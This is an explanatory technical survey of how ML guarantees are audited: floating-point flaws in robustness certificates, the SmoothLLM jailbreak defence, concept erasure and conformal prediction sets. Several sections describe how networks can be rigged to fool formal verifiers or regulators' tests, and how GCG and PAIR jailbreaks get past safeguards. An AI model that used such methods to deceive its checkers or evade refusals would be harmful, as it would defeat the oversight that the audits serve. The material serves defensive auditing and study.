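A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give it the wrong label. A robustness certificate rules this out around one particular input. It guarantees that no other input within a given distance, the perturbation radius, changes the model's output. For a classifier, an input x and a perturbation radius r, it states that

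class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

Robustness certificates look easier to audit than claims about privacy or removal, because one counterexample refutes most of them and the auditor needs only the finished model. But a certificate can still fail in use even if a search finds no counterexamples. The deployed computer may round numbers differently, attackers may violate the proof's assumptions, or the certified property may not be the one that keeps users safe.

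One simple certificate uses the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this gap can shrink with distance from the input, so the predicted class cannot change within radius r if the gap is larger than L · r. With a gap of 2 and an L of 5, the certificate holds for any radius below 0.4. Other verifiers pass the whole region of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and check that no other class can score highest.

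### The order of addition

Both kinds of proof usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) it can store only even numbers. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A neural network adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary between runs.

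Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers therefore prove facts about something other than the deployed network. Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by using interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds both outwards, so the interval always contains the exact answer. But Szász and colleagues prove that the interval may not contain the deployed network's answer. If the deployed machine can add numbers in any order, then for some list of numbers and some order of addition in the verifier, the machine can produce a result outside the verifier's interval.

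The hardest test case adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. Adding from left to right is exact at every step, and the verifier's interval contains only the correct sum, 512. If the machine starts with 2^53 instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues built sums like this into a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the result decides whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. Each version was 98.11% accurate when it worked normally and 0.11% accurate when the fault was active. They ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, one for every combination of two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes. They then gave every version to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

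| Test network | Where the fault was active | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision (two versions) | 32-bit arithmetic in one, 64-bit in the other | All eight |
| Sensitive to order, easy | Five of eight environments | None |
| Sensitive to order, medium | One of eight | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Sensitive to order, hard | None of eight | All eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the medium network to luck, since no theorem guarantees them. The evidence for the hard network is weaker than it looks in the table, because the fault never appeared in any environment they tried. An auditor who ran ordinary test images on the deployed system would easily notice the other faults, but only if the test used exactly the same settings as deployment. On one graphics processor, the easy network was 0.11% accurate with one image at a time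 and 98.11% accurate with batches of ten. Such a test could still miss a fault that affected only a few inputs.

### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for counterexamples to a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found false certificates only at perturbation radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. It found none at the radii that researchers normally certify for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3.

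Murray then altered the same networks so that very large numbers cancel in the last layer. In the MNIST network, this magnified the rounding error about a million times. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they are almost identical in exact arithmetic.

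Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found counterexamples for unaltered models and unaltered images, but many depend on how one measures distance. They trained 45 linear classifiers on pairs of digits. Their attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images when they accepted the rounded distance that standard software calculates, but on at most 0.16% when they required the true distance to be within the certified radius. They tested neural networks using only the rounded distance, so some of those counterexamples may lie just outside the certified radius. An auditor should therefore worry about rounding mainly when the developer has a reason to cheat or when the model runs at low precision.

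### Noise that leaves a trace

Randomized smoothing suits large networks because it makes no assumptions about their structure. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that answer, with p above one half, the certified radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The certifier estimates p from a sample, often of 100,000 copies, so the certificate has a small permitted chance of being wrong, typically 0.1%.

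The proof requires that a noisy copy of one input could also have come from a nearby input. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show that rounding can destroy this overlap, for much the same reason that it exposes the answer beneath private noise. They wrote a one-line classifier that checks whether a number's last digits are consistent with adding noise to 210/255. With a σ of 0.5, it returned "yes" for essentially every noisy copy of 210/255, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. But at 0, which is 0.82 away and therefore inside that radius, it returned "yes" for 46% of noisy copies, so the smoothed answer there was "no".

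The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with a normal one to pass a regulator's test on known images. Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers that nobody had rigged, and report success rates of up to 21.11% on MNIST, where the certificate allowed a 0.1% failure probability.

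### Repairing the arithmetic

No fixed safety margin is large enough to correct the certified radii of all models. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1 from its certified radius. They recommend calculating the radius in interval arithmetic and reporting the lower limit, which reduced their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero. This corrects rounding in the certifier, but not the rounding at every layer of a deep network.

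Murray's method covers both. It issues a certificate only if the gap between the top two classes is larger than

L · r + D,

where D limits how far rounding can move the gap for any input within the radius. A larger L would not do the same job, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted. On MNIST, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the rounding error in a high-precision run before deployment brought it back up to 27.52%.

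The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and specialised AI chips often use 16 bits or fewer. It also assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover operations that such chips merge or reorganise.

A verifier doesn't necessarily need the order of addition. For n numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in their sum is at most about (n − 1) · 2^−53 times the total of their absolute values, whatever the order. For the 514 numbers in the hard test case, that is about 1,026. If the verifier widened its answer of 512 by this much, the interval would include the troublesome 0, but such a wide interval means fewer certificates. Szász and colleagues instead favour fixing the deployment environment completely and having the verifier follow its exact order and precision.

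Voráček and Hein repair randomized smoothing by rounding the noisy image to whole pixel values and drawing those values directly from an exactly calculated distribution. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when they reused the same noise for all images, and the certified accuracy hardly changed. For the rigged one-line classifier, the repaired procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample at 0.82.

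An auditor could also verify the program code itself, including every rounding step. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show why rounding matters in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at 15.000003. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so an auditor cannot rely on them yet.

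### A premise about attacks on language models

A certificate can also depend on an assumption about attackers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt, replaces some randomly chosen characters in each copy, runs the model on every copy and checks which responses are harmful. It returns a harmful response if more than half are harmful, and a harmless one otherwise.

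Unlike the certificates above, this one gives the probability that the defence will defeat a particular attack. It covers attacks that add a suffix of carefully chosen characters to a harmful request. The certificate depends on the assumption that the attack always fails once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. Robey and colleagues call this assumption "simplifying", and their measurements support it only approximately. When they replaced 10% of the characters in each suffix, the success rate fell below 1%, but not to zero.

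Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how success declines as more characters change. They used 500 harmful requests, two open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2 and Vicuna) and two attacks. One, called GCG, searches for a suffix that often looks like nonsense. The other, PAIR, uses a language model to rephrase the request more persuasively. In every combination, success fell quickly at first and then levelled off. For GCG against Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

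success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives a rate of about 15% after two changes and 4.4% after six. The curve never falls below 1.3%, but the original premise needs a rate of zero. Part of the 1.3% may come from the judge, the program that decides whether a response is harmful. Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a reply as a jailbreak when the model merely responds that the scrambled prompt makes no sense.

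Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the premise with a weaker one, that once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with a probability no higher than a stated residual attack rate. Setting that rate to zero restores the original premise.

### From 24 changed characters to a probability

In the paper's worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, and the last 100 are the hostile suffix. The defence replaces 24 characters chosen at random from the whole prompt. An organisation accepts a residual attack rate of 5%, and the fitted curve first drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6.

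On average, ten of the 24 replacements fall in the suffix. The probability that exactly i of them do is

C(100, i) · C(140, 24 − i) / C(240, 24),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Adding this up for every i from 6 to 24 gives 0.978. In the remaining 2.2% of cases, too few suffix characters change, and the certificate cautiously assumes that the attack succeeds. A single copy therefore defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%.

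The original certificate also accounted for the chance that a random replacement picks the same character again, but the revision leaves this out. With an alphabet of 100 characters, including it lowers the result only to 92.7%.

With ten copies, the defence fails only if the attack succeeds on at least six, since a tie counts in the defender's favour. If each copy fails independently with a probability of 7.1%, the defence fails about once in 48,000 attempts, so the certified probability is 99.998%. The organisation wanted 95%, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but by this formula two would give 99.5%.

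The high figure for ten copies assumes that the premise holds for each attack prompt separately. The measurements don't establish this, because the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. An average of 5% could mean that every prompt succeeds 5% of the time, or that one prompt in 20 always succeeds, however many characters change, and the rest never do. In the second case, extra copies don't help against the prompts that always succeed.

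| What happens after six suffix characters change | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack fails (original premise) | 97.8% | 99.95% | 99.999998% |
| Each attack succeeds at most 5% of the time | 92.9% | 99.5% | 99.998% |
| 5% of attacks always succeed and the rest always fail | 92.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The last row gives the average over all attacks. The defence never stops someone who already has one of the prompts that always succeed. An auditor can tell these cases apart by making a few hundred altered copies of each known attack prompt and calculating a separate success rate, with a confidence limit, for each prompt.

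### Known attacks and new ones

Even a carefully measured success rate applies only to attacks like those tested. If 25 of 500 attacks succeed, a confidence limit can show that the rate for similar attacks is probably below about 7%. But attackers choose their methods and have an incentive to look for prompts that survive random changes, so future attacks may not come from the same source as the tested ones. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its proof covers every attack.

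The rate can vary greatly between attacks, as it does between these two. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR generally loses effectiveness more slowly than GCG and levels off at a higher success rate, because a persuasive sentence keeps its meaning when a few letters change. In tests by Robey and colleagues, the defence reduced GCG's success to below 1% but only halved PAIR's success against Vicuna and GPT-4. A certificate calculated from GCG alone would have been badly wrong for PAIR. Robey and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against their defence, and it did no better than the ordinary version, which offers some reassurance but is only one attempt.

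A failure rate of one in 48,000 applies to a single submission. Someone who submitted the same prompt 10,000 times would have about a 19% chance of at least one success, even if the premise held exactly.

A rate estimated from known attacks can therefore support only a conditional guarantee against new ones: if an attack survives six changed characters at most 5% of the time, the defence stops it with the calculated probability. The auditor can test whether the condition holds for other types of attack by estimating the rate from some types and checking it on a type left out. If the rate is much higher for that type, the developer should not extend the certificate to untested attacks.

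### A true certificate for the wrong property

Some certificates hold as stated but don't cover the failure that matters. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied decoders for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The decoders guess which of four movements a person is imagining, which could let them control a device. The main decoder was EEGNet, a small neural network, which Bindra trained and tested separately for each of nine people.

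The certificate in this study states that if the input moves by at most r, the network's scores move by at most L · r. This bound held for all nine people at every perturbation radius tested. Yet at a radius of 0.25, an attack reduced average accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7% (random guessing would give 25%). At a radius of 1, accuracy fell to about 3%.

Any network has to pass this check if L is a valid Lipschitz constant, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Even a decoder trained on shuffled labels, which did no better than chance in Bindra's control experiment, would pass. The check can expose a mistake in calculating L, but it doesn't show whether the decoder keeps giving the right answer.

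To guarantee the same answer, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival has to be larger than √2 · L · r. The factor √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. Suppose the gap is 2, L is 100 and the radius r is 0.25. The scores may then move by up to 25, and only a gap above about 35 would guarantee the same answer. When Bindra applied this stricter test, it certified no inputs at any radius above zero. Testing for the right property would therefore not have misled anyone, because the decoder would have received no certificate.

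Bindra concludes that the gap between certificate and performance does not depend on the type of decoder, because two older methods lost 33 and 24 percentage points of accuracy under the same attack. But Bindra didn't certify those decoders, so their losses show only that the attack works on them too. The L for EEGNet was also a crude estimate, the product of limits for each layer, and a tighter one might allow some useful certificates.

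A valid certificate that the predicted class won't change may still not give users what they need. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate may correctly guarantee the same mistake for every image within the certified radius. Murray reports the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified separately from the share that are certified. The radius can also be too small to cover realistic changes. At Murray's radius of 0.3 for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening a single black pixel to 0.3 uses up the whole radius. Bindra found that strong random noise in the EEG signal, with no attacker, reduced EEGNet's accuracy by 31 points.

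A certificate can also be too strict. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) give the example of a robot that confuses "yield" with "stop". An ordinary verifier would report a failure, even though the robot would still slow down. They propose grouping outputs by how dangerous it is to confuse them, and checking whether the output stays within a safe group. The analyst chooses the groups, so the auditor should check them against what the robot does after each mistake.

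## Auditing linear erasure guarantees inside nonlinear networks

A model that screens job applications may infer an applicant's gender from the text. Concept erasure tries to prevent this by editing the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, so that later layers cannot recover the attribute. The theorem behind the best-known method guarantees this only for linear functions of the representation, but the later layers of a neural network are nonlinear.

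### Equal means and linear readers

A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, with fixed weights, and adds a constant. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of an attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy that developers normally use to train classifiers. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this property holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation.

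Half of the proof follows from convexity. The average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction for the class mean. If all classes share one mean, that prediction is the same for all of them, so some constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor. The other half covers the case where the means differ. At the best constant guess, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is then proportional to the difference between the means, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

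The LEACE method makes the means equal while changing the data as little as possible on average. It maps a representation x to

x − W⁺PW(x − m),

where m is the overall mean, W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, this removes a single direction.

### Same mean, different spread

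Suppose one coordinate of the representation is −1 or 1 with equal probability for class A, and −3 or 3 with equal probability for class B. Both means are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A linear probe is a linear classifier that an auditor trains to predict the attribute from the representation. Training one with cross-entropy on these data gives a weight of zero and 50% accuracy. A probe that squares the coordinate gets 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so it is always right.

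Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. After a ReLU, the coordinate is 0 or 1 for class A and 0 or 3 for class B. The class means are then 0.5 and 1.5, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the attribute. If a second ReLU unit receives the coordinate with its sign reversed, the two outputs add up to 1 for class A and 3 for class B, so a linear probe on the next layer separates the classes perfectly.

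The same example shows that the theorem restricts loss but not accuracy. A rule that answers "B" whenever the original coordinate is above 2 is right for all of class A and half of class B, or 75% of the time, without contradicting the theorem. To refute linear guardedness itself, an auditor therefore has to compare losses.

Erasing the difference in spread as well can still leave differences that a nonlinear network can detect. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial predictors, which fail exactly when the classes have the same averages for all products of coordinates up to the polynomial's degree. Its method, QLEACE, equalises the classes' means and covariances. But a coordinate that is always −1 or 1 has the same mean and variance as one that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, and two layers of ReLU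 units can tell them apart. QLEACE also transforms each class differently, which can leave new traces of the class. On CIFAR-10 images edited with QLEACE, two modern types of image classifier eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images.

### Recovery inside DINOv2

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested LEACE inside DINOv2, a vision model. They trained the model to tell landbirds from waterbirds on 2,066 images in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They used LEACE to erase the background at layer 9, while all the network's parameters could still change. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds.

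They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. After erasure at layer 9, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained one 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. An AUROC of 0.98 means that, with balanced classes, some threshold classifies at least 90% of the backgrounds correctly. Within two more layers, the linear probes worked again. LEACE had equalised the means of the two backgrounds at layer 9, but their covariances still differed.

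Because the background perfectly predicted the training labels, training favoured any route that let background information get past the eraser. Fel and colleagues studied this effect by training a small network on labels that depended partly on one input feature. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the feature and 60.8% without it. They erased the feature during training and recalculated the eraser every 20 steps. After 600 to 800 steps, the network's accuracy was within one percentage point of 79.2%, even immediately after they recalculated the eraser. By the end, a linear probe explained at most 27% of the feature's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%.

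The network had stored the feature multiplied by a combination of other features that was positive as often as negative, so the product did not correlate with the feature. A later layer that also received the other features could undo the multiplication. The encoding did not depend on training, since a nonlinear probe explained about 94% of the feature's variance after linear erasure in an untrained network. Training strengthened the encoding, and the later layer learned to decode it.

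### Leakage within task classes

Erasure can also leave an attribute readable in a frozen network, which cannot learn to work around the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four frozen vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5 every time. The method guarantees that result, so it is not evidence about other photographs. On new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

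He and colleagues also looked at a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The lung is collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attack on the representations scored 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack still scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the representations reveal information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. An auditor who compared only 0.804 with 0.886 might miss this.

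Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score for a collapsed lung averages 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for those without it, whether or not they have a tube. The score then averages 0.88 over images with a tube and 0.11 over the others, and LEACE requires these averages to be equal. Lowering the score of every tube image by 0.77 would make them equal. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the score would then average 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so a linear probe could detect the tube. He and colleagues prove that some gap like this remains whenever the task and the attribute are associated and the task is still linearly readable.

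LEACE also reduced the AUROC of a linear detector of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis kept the detector's AUROC at 0.865, but an attack within diagnoses still scored 0.767. The evidence is weakest for patients with a tube and no collapsed lung, because each test fold had only 34 such images.

### Choosing probes and layers

An auditor should split the data into four parts, keeping each person's data in only one part. The first part is for fitting the eraser, the second for training the probes, the third for choosing among the probes, and the fourth for the final test. The auditor then runs the checks in the order that information passes through the network.

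| Check | Where | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the class means | Erased layer, on the data used to fit the eraser | The code does not carry out the method correctly |
| Compare a new linear probe's loss with a constant guess | Erased layer, on new people | Linear guardedness does not extend to new data |
| Train several kinds of nonlinear probe | Erased layer | Information remains that the theorem does not cover |
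| Train linear probes | Every later layer | The network has made the attribute linearly readable again |
| Test probes within each task class | Erased layer and output | The representation reveals more than the task label does |
| Change only the attribute in the input | Final output | The model uses the attribute |

Models such as DINOv2 keep a separate representation for each patch of an image, and language models keep one for each token. Erasing the attribute at one position may leave it at others, and later layers can bring it back to the erased position, so the auditor should probe the other positions too.

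An audit needs more than one kind of nonlinear probe, because one kind can miss information that another detects. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested an eraser on tweets labelled by dialect, where a constant guess would be right 50.1% of the time (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*). A neural network with four hidden layers was right 52.9% of the time, which looks close to chance, but a simple nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3%. They also trained each neural probe three times from different starting weights and reported the highest accuracy, since a single run can fail by bad luck.

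The right baseline depends on the claim. If 90% of the people are in one class, a constant guess is right 90% of the time, and a probe's predictions can be informative without being more accurate than that. Testing on equal numbers from each class avoids this problem. To measure leakage beyond what the task label reveals, the auditor should compare people with the same task label. The auditor should also run every probe on the unedited representation, because a probe that can't detect the attribute there can't show whether it was erased.

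### From probe accuracy to a bound

LEACE makes no claim about nonlinear readers, so a nonlinear probe has no promised value to refute. It can still show how much information is left. Let P and Q be the distributions of the erased representation for the two classes. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When each test example comes from either class with equal probability, no reader can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2. If a probe has accuracy a, then

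TV ≥ 2a − 1.

The auditor replaces the accuracy a with its lower confidence limit, calculated as for a privacy attack. Suppose a probe is right on 900 of 1,000 new people. The lower 95% limit on its accuracy is about 88%, so TV is at least 0.76. If the probe is right on only 550, the limit is about 52% and TV is at least 0.04. The 1,000 test examples must be independent, so several images of one patient don't count separately. To handle repeated images, He and colleagues resample whole patients.

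Weak leakage takes many examples to detect. If the best probe is right 52% of the time, an auditor needs about 3,900 test examples for an 80% chance that the lower confidence limit on its accuracy is above 50%. A test on 200 people would usually miss the leakage. The probe also needs enough training data, especially when the representation has hundreds of coordinates and the attribute is rare.

To check whether the theorem's own claim holds on new data, the auditor should measure the linear probe's loss there and put a confidence limit on how far it falls below the loss of the best constant guess. A clear improvement over that guess shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for new people, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which establishes equal means only for the distribution used to fit the eraser.

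### What a failed probe leaves open

As with privacy attacks, a probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is gone. A larger probe might find it, as might the same probe with more data or at a later layer. An attacker who knows how the eraser works may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that matches the means and covariances of a language model's representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes identified toxicity 71.3% of the time after the edit, and 84.9% of the time after the researchers mathematically reversed it.

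Sometimes an attribute is easy to recover with extra information, even though no probe can recover it from the representation alone. An example from He and colleagues uses two independent fair coin flips, one for the task and one for the attribute. The representation records only whether the two flips match. On its own, it contains no information about the attribute, so every probe is right half the time. But anyone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute with certainty. A network may get such extra information from another position or from a connection that skips the erased layer.

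A successful probe has limits too, because a network can contain an attribute without using it. To test for use, an auditor can change only the attribute, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, and see whether the output changes. Another test, suggested by Fel and colleagues, is to compare the model's accuracy immediately after a fresh erasure with the best accuracy achievable without the attribute. In their small network, this test showed that the model still used the attribute when a linear probe could barely find it.

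### The case for erasure

LEACE's theorem covers only linear predictors, so none of these experiments contradicts it. Linear erasure is also useful when the predictor is linear. If only a linear output layer follows the eraser, the average output must be the same for every class. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear layer after the eraser in their small network, the network could no longer get around the erasure, and its accuracy fell to chance. On the X-rays, LEACE lowered a linear attack's score within diagnoses from 0.822 to 0.606, though stronger attacks scored higher.

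For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes erasing the attribute at every layer in turn. This prevents linear probes from recovering the attribute at each layer, but the nonlinear computation between two erasers can still use any information about the attribute that the first one leaves.

Nonlinear erasers are designed to remove more than the difference in class means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) trains a projection to give the classes the same distribution, using a distance that is zero only when distributions are identical. It adds a LEACE step because the training objective does not explicitly force the means to be equal.

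In October 2026, Simai and colleagues reported results close to chance on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their eraser compresses each representation into a code, and a second network is trained to rebuild the original from the code and the person's gender. Training also penalises statistical dependence between the code and gender. If the code is independent of gender and the reconstruction is perfect, the code keeps everything except gender, assuming the rest of the content is independent of gender.

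The biographies are 53.7% male, so always guessing male would be right 53.7% of the time. On representations from BERT, an older language model, the strongest neural probe identified gender 54.67% of the time after erasure, and three other kinds of probe did so between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time. A separate probe still identified the profession 72.29% of the time, compared with about 80.5% before erasure. These are strong results, but accuracy on gender remained slightly above chance. On 100,000 test biographies, about the number Saillenfest and Lemberger set aside, an excess of one percentage point would be about six standard errors.

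Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee that the code is fully independent of the attribute, and their tests on the tweets show that some dependence remains. With 1,000 tweets per test, a test at the 5% level never rejected independence in 20 attempts on either of two datasets. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 attempts on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, when chance alone would produce about one rejection per dataset.

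Other comparisons of erasers still rely on linear probes. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (October 2026), Pont and Garth compared seven existing erasers on four datasets, including a version of Bias in Bios. They capped each method's leakage at 10%, on a scale where the unedited biographies scored 98%. The best of the seven was 59.5% accurate on the combination of profession and gender where accuracy was lowest, and separating gender from profession before erasure raised this to 83.5%. Their main comparison measures leakage with a linear probe, so it shows which methods best preserve task accuracy under that limit, but not which ones hide gender from a nonlinear network.

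## Auditing promised error rates: prediction sets and watermark detectors

Promises about how often a system errs on ordinary cases are easier to check than a claimed epsilon, which an audit can only refute. A developer might promise that a medical model's list of possible diagnoses includes the right one for 90% of patients, or that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags at most one human text in a million. An auditor who has a random sample from the relevant population and knows the correct answers can put both upper and lower bounds on such a rate. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 860 of 1,000 patients, Clopper–Pearson limits put the true rate between about 84% and 88%, which refutes a promise of 90% but supports one of 83%.

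However, the estimate applies only to the population the auditor sampled, and most of the failures described here happened because the cases or conditions differed from those the system's developers had planned for.

### How prediction sets work

Conformal prediction turns a model's uncertain answers into sets with a promised coverage, which is the share of cases where the set contains the right answer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, use a common version for multiple-choice questions:

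1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers. Give each a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the right answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a promised coverage of 1 − α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every possible answer in the same way and output the set of answers whose scores are no higher than the threshold.

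With 99 calibration cases and a promise of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.58, the system keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.42. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01 produce a set of two answers. If no answer reaches 0.42, the set is empty.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model needs larger sets.

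The proof relies on exchangeability, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) defines as the joint distribution of the cases staying the same in any order. This means someone who saw the 100 cases shuffled could not tell which one was new. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but patients from a later year or another hospital may not.

The promised 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of any one threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 860 correct sets out of 1,000 would refute a claim that this particular system covers 90% of patients, but would be weak evidence against exchangeability. With 10,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points, and the same result would show that the calibration and deployment data differ.

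### When calibration and deployment differ

Changing a model's settings can break exchangeability even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (October 2026) varied the temperature and quantization of eight small language models. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its top answers, and quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they deployed the models with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 90.2% when they had calibrated with the same settings. It averaged 63.9% across other calibration settings, and 50.8% for the worst of those.

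A simple case shows why temperature matters. Suppose the model prefers a wrong answer, and its raw score for the right answer is 2 lower. With only these two answers, the right one gets a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(2/T))

at temperature T, which is 27% at a temperature of 2 and 1.8% at 0.5. A developer who calibrated at a temperature of 2 might keep answers above 20%, and at 0.5 that rule drops the right answer. In the opposite direction, a developer who calibrated at 0.5 might keep answers above 1%. At a temperature of 2, far more answers pass that test, so coverage rises above the promise but the sets become less informative. Doula and Mühlhäuser found both effects, depending on the model and the dataset.

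In September 2026, Hu and Su found that other models' opinions can have the same effect. They calibrated four open models as each answered questions alone, then showed each model an invented conversation in which other AI models gave answers. The table shows one of three repetitions, with a promised coverage of 90%.

| What the other models said | Cases that lost coverage | Cases that gained coverage | Final coverage |
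|---|---|---|---|
| All gave the same wrong answer | 19.8% | 3.2% | 73.5% |
| They disagreed | 2.0% | 6.1% | 94.2% |
| All gave the right answer | 3.9% | 7.3% | 93.5% |

Coverage changes by the difference between the two middle columns, so it rises or falls depending on which way more right answers cross the threshold. An auditor who tested only the second or third condition would have concluded the guarantee was safe.

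The wrong answers can also make a model look more certain. Some systems act on their own when a prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise ask a person. When the invented conversation in Hu and Su's tests changed the top answer from right to wrong, a combination of the four models would have acted on the wrong answer in 12% of cases, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, in 71%.

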